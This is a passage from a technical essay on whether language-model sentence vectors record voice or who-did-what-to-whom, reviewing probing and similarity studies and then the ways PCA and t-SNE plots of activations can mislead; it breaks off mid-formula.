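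Intervening on a model's internal signals can show what information it uses. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) gave four models pairs of unfinished passives such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The models favoured the right kind of noun for both prompts in 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% by chance. For the pairs that Qwen 3 4B got right, transferring the signals on 1.74% of its internal connections from one prompt to the other reproduced 85% of the difference in preference. The models evidently use the verb to predict what kind of agent follows "by", but all the prompts are passive, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of voice.

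The method in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) could help identify what a voice probe relies on. Brinkmann and colleagues added up the token vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B into one vector per sentence and trained linear probes for properties such as number, gender and tense. They used a second network to split the model's state into thousands of simpler features, many of them recognisable, such as one for plural nouns. Removing the features that mattered to the probes in two or more languages cut the probes' average accuracy to 61%. For voice, the same procedure could show whether a probe depends on a feature for the word "was" or on one for the passive itself. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text the model generated.

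## Comparing passive paraphrases with role reversals

Even a perfect voice probe can't show whether a sentence's vector depends more on voice or on who did what to whom. A direct test is to take a sentence such as "the lawyer saved the author" and check whether its vector is closer to that of its passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", or that of its role reversal, "the author saved the lawyer". Earlier work tested whether sentence vectors record the agent at all.

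### Finding the agent with a probe

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, trained a classifier to decide whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb, using the sentence's vector and codes for the two words. They generated the sentences with a program so that the same event, such as a professor helping a student, appeared in many forms, including active sentences, passive ones and relative clauses. Every noun referred to a person and every verb described something any of them could do, so the classifier couldn't rely on plausibility. A simpler version from 2016 used a small set of active and passive sentences and kept the noun and verb in the question fixed.

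The noun–verb pairs in the test questions never occurred in the training questions, which ruled out memorised pairs. Bag-of-words vectors, which can't record who helped whom, served as a check on the sentences themselves, since a score well above 50% would have exposed an accidental cue. The classifier had 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples for each task:

| Encoder | Is the noun before the verb? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
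|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.0% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| LSTM autoencoder, trained on noisy input | 92.9% | 63.7% | 99.0% |
| Skip-thought, one direction | 93.2% | 62.3% | 96.6% |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 88.7% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| InferSent | 86.4% | 50.1% | 97.2% |

Three encoders did clearly but modestly better than chance on the agent question, since random variation in the test questions moves a score by about 1.6 points either way. InferSent scored at chance, even though it was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which should often depend on who did what. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders handle negation with a shortcut, linking "not" to the next verb. A similar shortcut wouldn't work for identifying the agent, which can come before or after the verb.

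The agent scores may understate what the vectors contain. In a simple clause, word order and voice together determine the agent, but the classifier has to combine them with the noun and the verb, and relative clauses complicate the rule further. The classifier had only 4,000 examples to learn this from, whereas Adi and colleagues trained their word-order classifier on 150,000 sentences. Ettinger and colleagues kept the classifier simple because they wanted to find information that is easy to extract.

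### Lawyers, authors and near-synonyms

Denning and colleagues measured the distances directly, using 94 active sentences in which either person could plausibly have done the action. They wrote four variants of each sentence and computed the cosine similarity between each variant and its original. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and two larger models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They used the marker vector as the sentence vector for BERT and the vector of the full stop for the other three models.

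| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Similarity rank in all four models | Human ratings | Bag-of-words cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | 1st | low | 1.00 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | 2nd | high | 0.88 |
| The attorney rescued the writer | 3rd | high | 0.57 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | 4th | low | 0.50 |

The role reversal was closer than the passive in every model, with z-scores of 8.34 for BERT, 8.23 for GPT-2, 6.86 for Llama 2 and 7.14 for Persimmon. The test ranks the differences across the 94 sentence sets, and the z-score reaches its maximum of about 8.4 only if they all point the same way, so the reversal was closer in almost every set for BERT. The results were least consistent for Llama 2, but the reversal was still closer in an estimated 77% to 91% of sets. These figures are for the last layer, and the result held in the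 other layers too.

About 120 people rated the similarity of such pairs on a scale from 1 to 100, and their judgements showed the opposite pattern (z = 9.27). Each person saw only one pair of each kind, mixed with unrelated pairs, to make the purpose of the study hard to guess. They rated the passive and the near-synonyms, which keep the roles the same, about equally high, and the two variants with reversed roles about equally low.

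Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the vectors more than roles do. The last column of the table suggests another explanation. It gives the cosines for a bag of words in which all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A bag of words has no syntax, yet it puts the four variants in the same order as all four models. The reversal keeps every word, the passive adds "was" and "by", and the near-synonyms replace all three content words. (In a real model "lawyer" and "attorney" have similar vectors, so the lower two cosines would be higher, but the models still ranked those variants last.)

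Denning and colleagues acknowledge that shared words may explain why the near-synonyms ranked so low, and say that the important comparison is between the passive and the reversal. But those two also differ in how many words they share with the original. The finding about distances still stands, because "was" and "by" are part of the English passive. The experiment can't show whether the models neglected roles or just gave a lot of weight to shared words.

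### Twelve ways of giving someone milk

Their second experiment removes this imbalance. It uses 1,200 sentences in 50 sets. Each set has 12 structures, each written with two different givers. The structures include "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "The woman was given the milk by the man". Swapping the giver and the recipient changes only the word order, so "The man gave the woman the milk" shares as many words with "The woman was given the milk by the man" as with "The man was given the milk by the woman".

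Denning and colleagues grouped the pairs by how many of three features differed: the voice, the form of the object ("the woman the milk" or "the milk to the woman"), and whether the sentence used an "it was" construction. When one feature differed, sentences with the same giver were closer than sentences with opposite givers in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, but BERT showed no reliable difference. When two or three features differed, only GPT-2 showed a reliable difference, and sentences with opposite givers were closer. Human raters judged sentences with the same giver more similar in all three groups.

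The order of the nouns could explain much of this. A count over the 12 structures shows how often two sentences with the same giver also mention the man and the woman in the same order:

| Features that differ | Pairs of structures | Same giver, same noun order | GPT-2: which pairs are closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 17 | same giver (z = 5.06) |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | opposite givers (z = 2.78) |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | opposite givers (z = 4.46) |

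If sentence vectors reflected noun order but not roles, sentences with the same giver would be more similar in the first group, and sentences with opposite givers would be more similar in the other two, with the largest difference in the last. GPT-2's results have this pattern.

When none of the three features differed, sentences with opposite givers were closer than sentences with the same giver in all four models, most clearly in BERT (z = 17.05). But if this group includes every pair in a set, the comparison is uneven, because 12 of the 22 opposite-giver pairs have exactly the same structure and words, which no same-giver pair can have.

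Cosines depend on all the numbers in a vector, so Denning and colleagues also checked whether any subset of those numbers recorded roles. They subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the two sentences had the same giver. They trained it on ten of the twelve structures and tested it on the other two, for all 66 possible pairs of test structures. Many accuracies were reliably above chance, but most were below 60%. In the best layer, the fifth of GPT-2, the average was somewhere between 59% and 67%, and individual tests ranged from 32% to 99.5%. A score of 32% on a yes-or-no question suggests that the classifier had learned a rule that worked for the training structures but failed systematically on the new ones, as a rule based on noun order could.

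BERT's attention heads gave better results. An attention head computes how much each token draws on every other token, and this version of BERT has 144. A classifier of the same kind reached 79% using a single head's weights between the main words. In that head, both the verb and the word for the thing given drew more on the giver than on the recipient, across most structures. Picking the best of 144 heads slightly inflates the result, but many other heads also tracked the roles. BERT therefore computes something close to who the giver is, although its sentence vector hardly reflects it. Denning and colleagues leave open whether these heads affect the model's predictions.

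### Shared words in tests of embedding models

Word overlap can change whether a paraphrase or a reversal moves the vector more. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) studies cosine thresholds in agent systems, using faithful restatements and reversals of decisions. A natural reversal keeps most of the original wording, with an overlap of about 0.72 (shared words divided by distinct words across both texts), while a full restatement has an overlap of only about 0.06. When this difference was not corrected, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When overlap was balanced, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

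Those reversals describe opposite decisions rather than swapped roles. But the sentences about the lawyer and the author show a milder version of the same imbalance, with a word overlap of 1 for the reversal and 0.67 for the passive.

Some tests deliberately include an imbalance in shared words. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) starts with a sentence such as "The snake bites the tiger" and a paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". A program converts the original into a graph of who does what to whom, swaps the two animals and turns the graph back into text, producing the foil "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model has to place the paraphrase closer to the original than the foil, even though the foil shares more words with the original. This is a realistic test for a search system, because users won't equalize the word overlap between their queries and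 the texts they search. But a failure could mean either that the model missed the roles or that it only gave too much weight to the shared words.

Embedding models should have an advantage here, because they are usually trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, but the older ones showed little of it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Text Embedding Models Understand Syntax?*, found that two widely used types gave "Cats chase mice" and "Mice chase cats" very similar vectors. They also had ChatGPT write and score thousands of sentence pairs, then correlated the models' cosines with its scores. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 12 models averaged between 13 and 23 on pairs that changed the voice or inverted the sentence, and between 20 and 42 on pairs that changed the order or relations of the things described.

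The low scores on voice are hard to interpret. If most pairs in that group mean the same thing, their similarity scores will barely vary, and even a good encoder can have a low correlation with them. The test also scores the two groups separately, so it never compares a passive with a reversal.

Zhang and colleagues report that adding similar examples to the training data helps considerably, but the benefit may depend on the examples. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021) describes models that were trained further to judge whether two questions with nearly the same words in a different order were paraphrases. This training did not improve how the models combined word meanings into phrase meanings, and some measures got worse. The distance between the swapped words reliably predicted the right answer, so a model could do well on these pairs without distinguishing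 who did what.

### One token, linear classifiers and older models

Denning and colleagues anticipate the objection, among others, that they took each sentence's vector from a single token. They reply that averaging over all tokens led to the same conclusions, as did using BERT's vector for the verb. They add that in the other three models, only the last token can depend on the whole sentence.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, took the full stop's vector from seven language models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and trained a separate network to write out the preceding sentence from it. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", with 80 possible nouns in either order, the network was right every time in every layer they tested. All these sentences were active, so the result shows that the vector records which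 noun came first, which is enough to infer who helped whom. It doesn't show that the vector represents agents the same way in active and passive sentences.

McCoy and colleagues also found a formula that closely approximates these vectors:

$$v \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Each word has a vector $f_i$ and each position in the sentence has a vector $r_i$. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ are fixed numbers that turn the result into a vector of the right length. According to this formula, reversing the roles in "the lawyer saved the author" moves the vector by

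$$W\big[(f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{author}}) \otimes (r_{\text{subject}} - r_{\text{object}})\big]$$

Reversing the roles can move the sentence vector only a short distance, even if the roles are perfectly recoverable. Suppose $W$ leaves lengths unchanged, the noun vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the vectors for subject and object have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. The reversal then moves the sentence vector by $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.63$. Replacing "lawyer" with an unrelated noun moves it by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, more than twice as far.

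For more varied sentences, including passives, the formula worked better when $r_i$ stood for a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence than when it stood for the word's place in the grammatical structure. In a code based on these positions, making a sentence passive adds two words and so changes the position of every original word, while reversing the roles only swaps two nouns. Such a code could produce the result of Denning and colleagues' first experiment and still record everything needed to work out who saved whom.

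Encoders may differ in this respect. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) cites earlier work in which positions in a grammatical tree fitted BERT's marker vector better than positions counted from either end of the sentence.

One objection is that the classifiers were linear. Denning and colleagues answer that linear methods have found truth, sentiment and many other concepts in language models, so roles would have to be stored in a different format for linear classifiers to miss them. The formula gives a good reason to expect this. A single direction can separate positive from negative sentences about any topic, but in the formula, the direction that separates a sentence from its role reversal depends on the two nouns, so it is different for a lawyer and an author than for a doctor and a nurse. Denning and colleagues' classifier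 was trained and tested on the same 50 sets of nouns, so it could in principle have learned a direction for each set, but this is much harder than learning one.

A transformer can also use more than a single vector. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, correctly converted 94% of McCoy and colleagues' active sentences into the passive, many of them with relative clauses. Editing the model's internal vectors could make it behave as if an adjective had been attached to the subject instead of the object. These edits worked much less often when McCoy and colleagues changed only the moved words' own vectors and not the traces of those words in other tokens' vectors. By contrast, editing a word's own vectors was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Information about structure is evidently spread over many tokens.

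The nouns' own vectors mix role with grammar. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to distinguish subjects from objects using multilingual BERT's vectors for individual nouns. In the best layers, accuracy passed 90% for most of the 24 languages tested. They then applied the classifiers to passive subjects, which they had kept out of the training data. Passive subjects should look like other subjects if the vectors record only grammar, and like objects if they record only roles, since passive subjects and objects are both usually patients. The classifiers did not clearly group them with either.

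The classifiers were also more likely to label a noun as a subject if it referred to something animate, even among nouns with the same grammatical function. They can therefore do well on ordinary text partly by recognising what kinds of things tend to act. This doesn't help them tell subject from object when the nouns are "lawyer" and "author", since both are animate.

The remaining objection is to the choice of models. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, and Llama 2 and Persimmon from 2023. Denning and colleagues used models trained only to predict words because they wanted to know what this training produces by itself. They accept that other architectures, other texts or training on human feedback might change the result, but point out that Llama 2 and Persimmon did no better than BERT and GPT-2, though they are much larger.

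Models learn something about roles from predicting words. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, froze their main layers, and tested how well a linear probe picked out the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" On a scale from 0 to 100, the probe scored between 36 and 45, compared with 24 to 26 for untrained models and 45 to 66 when the whole model was trained on the questions. These scores don't measure what a sentence vector contains, because the probe read the vectors of individual words and the input word vectors could still adapt to the task.

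In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested whether sentences and their paraphrases have matching neighbours in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The match was poor in the early layers, good in the middle ones and worse again in the last. Last-token vectors seemed to show similar patterns, but less clearly. At least one paraphrase is passive, "The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules". But the other sentences in the collection had different meanings and mostly different words, so a vector that recorded only the topic could do well. The collection would need role reversals to test whether the paraphrase is still closest when another sentence has the same words with the roles swapped.

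### Does training on translation explain the 2014 result?

In the 2014 picture, each passive about the card was in the same cluster as its active paraphrases, and the reversals were in the other cluster. In Denning and colleagues' models, the reversal was closer to the original sentence than the passive was. Word overlap doesn't explain this difference, because it made the task harder for the 2014 network. In a bag of words, "She gave me a card in the garden" has a cosine of 0.56 with its passive and 0.75 with its reversal, a larger gap than for the sentence about the lawyer (0.88 and 1).

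The models' different training may explain this. The translation decoder had to get the giver right from the sentence vector alone. In GPT-2, the vector of a full stop helps predict the next token. Whatever follows "The lawyer saved the author." may depend only weakly on who did the saving, and the model can retrieve that information from the earlier tokens when necessary.

But that argument combines two differences, the task of translating and the bottleneck of a single vector. The autoencoder in Ettinger and colleagues' test also had to pass everything through one vector, and a probe could identify the agent from that vector only 63.7% of the time. Skip-thought, which predicts neighbouring sentences, scored about the same. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that the choice of architecture and training task matters little for roles. They didn't test a translation encoder, so their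 results don't rule out that translation is special.

Translation training may not generally bring passives closer to their paraphrases, either, since the only two passives in the 2014 picture are of a kind that French doesn't have. If tested on a few hundred ordinary passives, Sutskever and colleagues' network might have given the same result as Denning and colleagues' models, leaving no contrast to explain.

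None of these studies settles the question. A suitable experiment would train three versions of the same encoder on the same English sentences, one to translate, one to copy its input and one to predict the next sentence. All three would have the same single-vector bottleneck. Denning and colleagues' 94 sets could then show which versions place the passive closer to the original sentence than the reversal, and their sentences about giving milk could repeat the test with balanced vocabulary. If translation is responsible, only the translation encoder should favour the passive. The effect should also be stronger for passives that translators usually turn into active sentences. Training one encoder to translate into French and another into Chinese could test this.

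## How principal components can misrepresent a network's activations

Anyone running that experiment would probably plot the vectors as well as measure the distances between them. Using a few hundred sentences would remove the small-sample problems of the 2014 picture, but some other problems would remain. Most of the variance in a network's activations can be in numbers the network barely uses, and PCA can produce tidy shapes that come only from the order or the source of the sentences.

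### A few very large coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate (each number in a vector) contributes to cosine similarity, which can be written as a sum of one term per coordinate. They averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, for four transformers whose vectors have 768 coordinates. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, one coordinate supplied 76% and the top three together supplied 97%. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6%.

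PCA subtracts the mean, so a coordinate with a large mean distorts a plot only if it also varies a lot. The first principal component then points almost straight along that coordinate. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate has a mean of 180, compared with about −0.08 for the others, and its variance is also exceptionally high.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much such coordinates determine which tokens count as similar by deleting them and recomputing the cosines. After they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. They report similar conclusions for straight-line distance, which PCA uses.

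When Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' word probabilities barely changed. The mismatch between the coordinates' dominance and their effect on the output was milder in BERT. The dominant coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first token in the text.

This could spoil a comparison of voices if the sentence vector is an average over tokens. Suppose that in one coordinate the first token has the value 240 and every other token about 0. "The lawyer saved the author." has six tokens, counting the full stop, so its average is about 40. The role reversal also has six tokens and the same average, while the passive has eight tokens and an average of about 30. A PCA plot would put the active and passive sentences in two tight groups, with each active sentence right beside its reversal. The plot would seem to show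 that the network records voice and ignores roles, although the axis measures only length. The component's weights can be checked for this problem. Their squares add up to 1, so if one square is close to 1, the axis is almost entirely a single coordinate of the vector.

The usual remedy is standardising, the rescaling described earlier, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on four collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising brought the cosines between the words' vectors closer to the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. The late layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, then matched the ratings as well as the middle layers did. Subtracting the mean without dividing also helped most models, but not the final layers of GPT-2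 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates still varied too much, so a PCA plot from those layers needs the division as well.

The standard deviations should come from a large corpus, because standardising over only the few plotted sentences would inflate coordinates that differ by tiny, meaningless amounts. If the coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of 20 across ordinary sentences, standardising shrinks the gap of 10 between active and passive to half a unit, and differences in the other 767 coordinates can become visible in the plot.

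### Cosine closeness and linguistic information

Nastase and Merlo question more broadly whether the angle between vectors reflects the linguistic information they contain at all. For each sentence, they took the average vector, the marker vector and the vector of one random token from four models of the BERT family, and ran probes for 216 tasks. Electra's three vectors were nearly perpendicular but did about equally well on the tasks, while RoBERTa's were close together but gave very different results.

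They also trained a small network to match sentences that have the same sequence of phrases, such as a singular noun phrase followed by a plural prepositional phrase and a singular verb phrase. It had to squeeze each 768-number vector into five numbers. With BERT and Electra, a network trained on one kind of vector worked about as well on the other kinds, so the information about phrases seems to sit in the same place in all of them. (With DeBERTa the method didn't work.)

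Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates, which the cosine doesn't reflect. The fixed offset mentioned earlier could explain the Electra result more simply. Adding an offset of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 1 gives a new vector whose cosine with the original is only $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.10$. Nastase and Merlo used the models' raw vectors, so their results can't rule this out.

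Their comparison is also unusual, because most uses of the cosine compare the same kind of vector for two different sentences, whereas they compared different kinds of vector for the same sentence. The results are a good reason not to infer from a cosine what a probe could recover, but they don't show that the cosine ranks sentences badly. PCA handles fixed offsets well if all the vectors are of one kind. But in a plot that combined averages and marker vectors of active, passive and reversed sentences, the first axis would mostly separate the averages from the marker vectors.

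### Variance and importance

GPT-2 and XLNet have coordinates with enormous variance and little influence. The reverse, little variance and much influence, occurs in the small network described earlier that learned one simple and one complicated feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave that network lists of 32 ones and zeros. One output had to copy a particular input, and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

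To measure how prominent a feature is, they predicted the network's centred vector $\phi$ from the feature's value $f$ by linear regression:

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f - \phi \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi \rVert^2}$$

If a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the inputs and shifts the average vector by a distance $\delta$, it contributes $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the total variance. Both features here were present in half the inputs. The copied input accounted for over 50% of the variance and the odd-or-even feature for about 5%, so the copied input shifted the vector roughly three times as far.

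In the plot of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters that matched the copied input, and the odd-or-even feature wasn't visible. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still got the copied input right every time, but its odd-or-even answers were at chance until they kept at least four. The direction missing from the plot still controlled the odd-or-even answer. Adding the average difference between odd and even cases to a vector, or subtracting it, flipped that answer for every test input without changing the copied-input answer. This took a smaller change to the vector than flipping the copied-input answer did.

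Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and features it learned earlier took up more variance. Training on the hard odd-or-even feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a complicated feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over several intermediate results. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

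Features present in 10% of the data accounted for less of the variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This is partly because the variance of a binary feature, $p(1-p)$, is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. For the same reason, voice will account for much less of the variance in a plot of ordinary text, where passives are rare, than in a plot with equal numbers of active and passive sentences.

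Who did what to whom depends on whether a total is odd or even, like the odd-or-even feature. Each of the four sentences about the lawyer and the author gets one point if the author comes first and one if the sentence is passive, and the lawyer is the agent when the total is even. Suppose an encoder moves the vector by ±3 along one axis for voice, ±2 along a second for the first noun and ±1 along a third for the agent. The first two components then explain 93% of the variance, and the plot is a rectangle with one sentence at each corner. The two sentences in which the lawyer saves the author are at diagonally opposite corners, so no straight line in the plot separates them from the other two. In the full space, "the lawyer saved the author" is 7.2 units from its passive and 4.5 from its role reversal, but a decoder that uses the third axis would still name the rescuer correctly every time.

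The bag-of-words vectors of the card sentences had the same diagonal arrangement, but their plot kept 100% of the variance, so no direction outside it could separate the two meanings. The two plots would look much alike, and the explained variance would be the only hint that the other encoder might record the roles, which the bag-of-words encoder can't do.

Which features explain the most variance also depends on the layer. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences generated from a grammar. At the end of the encoder, the type of sentence structure explained the most variance. Just before the output, the identity of the nouns in particular roles explained the most, well ahead of number or tense, possibly because a noun has many possible values and tense has only two. Plots of the same sentences might therefore group them by construction at the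 end of the encoder and by agent just before the output.

The harder feature sometimes accounts for more of the variance, so assuming that PCA always understates it would not correct these distortions. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its colour, although the networks had learned colour first. In small networks like the one above, combining a common training method with randomly switching off units produced a slight bias towards the harder feature.

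Comparisons between networks have the same problem. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared the similarities that different networks assigned to the same pairs of inputs. A network trained on both features was very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Several networks trained only on the hard feature weren't even particularly similar to one another. So if a translation encoder and an autoencoder produced matching PCA plots of active, passive and reversed sentences, that would be poor evidence that both record the roles equally well.

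Prominence can also affect what later classifiers learn. When both features predicted a label reliably and equally well, classifiers trained on the network's vectors relied mostly on the easy one. In ordinary text the first noun is usually the agent, so a probe trained to identify the agent might likewise end up detecting noun order. A PCA plot does show that a property aligned with a leading axis is associated with a large part of the distances between vectors in that sample.

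### Arches and waves

Elman plotted how a network's state changed from word to word. Each state keeps much of the one before it, so the change is gradual, and PCA plots of gradual change have a characteristic shape even when the change is random.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out this shape for a point that takes a random step $\xi_t$ at each moment:

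$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. For a long walk of $n$ steps, component $k$ then explains a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, which is 60.8% for the first and 15.2% for the second. The position along component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

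For a random walk, the first component follows $\cos\theta$, which runs steadily from one end to the other, and the second follows $\cos 2\theta$, which goes down and comes back up. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and got almost exactly the predicted curves. A clean arch that captures three quarters of the variance can therefore come from chance.

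The effect appears even in single sentences. Suppose each new word moves a network's state by one unit in a direction at right angles to all earlier moves. For $n$ words, the variance along component $k$ is then proportional to $1/\sin^2(\pi k/2n)$. The two plotted components explain 84% of the variance for "the lawyer saved the author" and 80% for "the author was saved by the lawyer". Each plot is an arch that turns at the middle word, which is "saved" in both sentences. This imaginary network does nothing special at the verb, so a turn there doesn't show that a network works out the roles when it reaches the verb. Elman's plots are less prone to the effect because their axes come from the whole training set.

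Waves can also come from poor alignment. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case in which every neuron has the same bump of activity $z(t)$, scaled by its own factor $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$:

$$a_i\, z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

Without the shifts, one component explains everything, but the shifts add a second component shaped like the bump's slope, first up and then down, even though there is no second process. Sentences could produce a similar effect if a researcher lined them up by word number. "Saved" is the third word of the active sentence and the fourth of the passive, so an identical response to the verb in both could create an extra component. Lining the sentences up by the verb would avoid this.

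Shinn (2023) named these patterns phantom oscillations. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that any data that vary smoothly in time or space tend to give wave-like components, so very different datasets can have similar ones. A wave-like component by itself therefore reveals little about the process that produced the data.

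A plot with one vector per sentence is safer, as long as the sentences don't form a series. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied random walks that are pulled back towards their starting point. The stronger the pull, the more evenly the variance spreads over the components. At full strength the points are independent, and no arch is expected. Several hundred unrelated active, passive and reversed sentences should behave like these independent points. But if each sentence extended the previous one by a phrase, an arch would be likely, and the passives, which are two words longer, might sit further along it.

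An arch or wave can still contain real structure if it differs from what smoothness alone would produce. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) uses this argument for a network that had learned properties of atomic nuclei. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, and the slower ones explain more variance. But the first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Switching between even and odd is the fastest oscillation possible, so it should come last in data that are merely smooth. The order of points along an arch is also more trustworthy than the arch's bend, because the first component puts the states in the right order even in a random walk.

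### The same direction on another dataset

People often name a component by reading the sentences at its two ends. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a name that fits one dataset may not fit another. They computed BERT's marker vector for 624,712 sentences from four sources and found the ten sentences with the highest values in a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

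To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values in one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as the network's own coordinates, and each coordinate had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences at the extreme of any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so each has its own group of neighbouring sentences at the extreme. A linear classifier could tell the sources apart with high accuracy.

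Some directions keep part of their meaning from one source of text to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate increased. It did for 27.0% of word-coordinate pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. In 5.9% of pairs, the word's frequency rose in both sources or fell in both. That is more than the 3% or so expected if the sources were unrelated, but most of the trends in one source didn't carry over to the other.

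Like any other direction, a principal component that separates "the lawyer saved the author" from its passive could reflect something other than voice. Calling it the voice axis might describe a plot of a few hundred such sentences well, but in news reports, the sentences furthest towards the passive end might be the longest ones or those with "was" in them. If someone keeps the axis fixed and adds sentences with other nouns, verbs and tenses, and the passives still land on the same side, there is some reason to trust the name. Computing new axes for the new sentences wouldn't test it, since PCA might then find a different direction that also separates the voices.

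## What t-SNE and UMAP maps distort

Adding a new sentence to a PCA plot takes one subtraction and two dot products, because the axes are fixed directions. t-SNE and UMAP have no such axes. They assign each point a position directly, then move the points until close neighbours in the full space are close neighbours on the page.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, starts by turning distances into probabilities. For a sentence with vector $x_i$, every other sentence $j$ gets the probability

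$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The program sets it separately for each sentence so that the probabilities have the perplexity the user chose. Perplexity is $2^H$, where $H = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy, and acts as an effective number of neighbours. For example, probability spread evenly over 30 sentences has a perplexity of 30. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. The program then combines the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, so that the values for all pairs of the $n$ sentences add up to 1.

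The positions $y_i$ on the map have probabilities too, but these come from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

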